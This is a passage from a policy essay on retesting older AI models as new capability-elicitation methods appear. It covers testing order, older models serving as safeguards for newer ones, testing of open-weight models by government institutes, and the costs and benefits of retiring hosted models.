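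A developer can save effort by trying a new method on its strongest model first. If that model stays well below the danger level, the weaker ones probably do too, though not always, because the same scaffold can help one model and hinder another. If the strongest model reaches the danger level, the developer should check the older models next, especially those it released with lighter safeguards because they had seemed safe.

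Older models can also be part of the safeguards on newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, handles sensitive topics for Fable 5. A method that made Opus 4.8 much better at those topics would weaken that safeguard, so Anthropic has a reason to keep testing Opus 4.8 even if few customers choose it.

It is less clear who should test old open-weight models. The developer may earn nothing from them or have gone out of business. Government institutes are well placed to do it because they can download the weights without the developer's cooperation. They could also try one new method on many companies' models at once, which would be cheaper than having every company repeat the work.

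### What retiring old models solves

Retiring a hosted model removes most of the need to test it, because customers can't apply new methods to a model they can't reach. Anthropic's reports have to cover the models in public use on a date shortly before publication, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic can therefore leave out a model it has stopped using altogether. A strict rule would require companies to retest each model on schedule or withdraw it, so the company that earns money from an old model would have to pay for keeping it safe.

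Under such a rule, customers may have to rebuild and recheck products that worked well with the old model. Retiring a model also has no effect on weights that have already been stolen or on copies of a published model.

Retiring a model ends outside research on it. Yet tests of retired models could show how quickly discoveries of unused capability slow down as a model ages, which developers need to know to decide how often to retest. Developers could keep a few retired models available to approved researchers, who would test the same weights every year with the best methods of the time. After a few years, developers could replace the guessed rates in the interval formula with measured ones.
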